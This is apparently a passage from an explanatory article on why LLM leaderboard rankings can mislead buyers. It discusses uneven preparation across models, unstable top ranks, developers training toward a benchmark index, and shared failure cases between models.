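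*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar improvement in agreement using a single training example from each benchmark, which makes the approach practical for the many benchmarks without training data.

These are good reasons to think some disagreement between leaderboards comes from unequal preparation. But the models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, a 200-fold difference. Different benchmarks can easily produce similar rankings when some of the models are tiny, so the results may not hold for a handful of leading models of similar quality. Outsiders often can't fine-tune those models to check whether they do.

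Zhang and colleagues say that their method measures a model's potential, not its performance as released. Each model's 24 scores come from 24 separately trained copies, for a total of 1,464 copies across all models. A model that ranks first is therefore a good starting point for making 24 specialized models, but the ranking doesn't show that one system can do all 24 tasks, as an AGI would have to.

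### Acting on a rank

A firm that buys the top-ranked model may get the wrong one for its work. In Zhu's test, predictions of a model's score on one benchmark from its average on the others were typically off by about half a standard deviation. Suppose the average predicts that one model will beat another on a work benchmark by half a standard deviation. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the predicted order will be wrong almost a quarter of the time. The risk may be higher for models released together, because part of the average's accuracy comes from the difference between old models and better, newer ones.

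The very top of a ranking can be especially unreliable. Hardy and colleagues re-ranked the open models by their estimate of the general factor, after correcting for the effects of tuning and contributors. Only one of the models in the original top 1% stayed there, although about 90% of models remained within the top tenth. The corrected ranking also depends on assumptions and isn't necessarily right. Still, if a reasonable change in method replaces nearly all the leaders, a buyer shouldn't pay much extra for first place. The insurer could use the leaderboard to choose five or six recent models, then test them on its own past claims.

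Developers can also make an index less informative without cheating, by training toward it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that selects training documents by their similarity to examples from chosen benchmarks. The researchers kept the test questions out of the training data, and the models still improved. Targeting one benchmark produced a specialist, while targeting a varied set produced a model with broader abilities.

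Suppose that past models with higher index scores were also better tutors, because larger models did better at both. If the index doesn't test tutoring and a developer chooses training data to raise the index score, the next model can score higher without tutoring any better. The old correlation then no longer helps a school decide whether to buy that model. Hardy and colleagues raise a related concern about their own work, that developers could use a better map of benchmarks to pursue the general factor and neglect safety or robustness.

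Gains on one test can also accompany losses on another. In Hardy and colleagues' data, models set up with a chat template did much better at following instructions but worse on MuSR, a test of reasoning from stories, after allowing for general ability. The models also differed in other ways, so the comparison doesn't prove that the tuning caused the loss. A developer who watched only the average score might not notice the loss.

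Rankings also don't show whether models fail on the same cases. The insurer might use two highly ranked models to check each other, each of which decides 5% of claims wrongly. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on 250 of 100,000 claims. If the second model fails on half the claims that the first gets wrong, both would be wrong on 2,500. The models' scores and ranks would be the same in either case.

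Models that learn from similar text may well share mistakes. The linked items that Hardy and colleagues found are consistent with that, although similar wording or format could also explain them. If evaluators publish each model's result on every item, buyers can count how often two models fail the same item. Evaluators should also keep a list of the items that every leading model fails, even though removing them wouldn't change the ranking.
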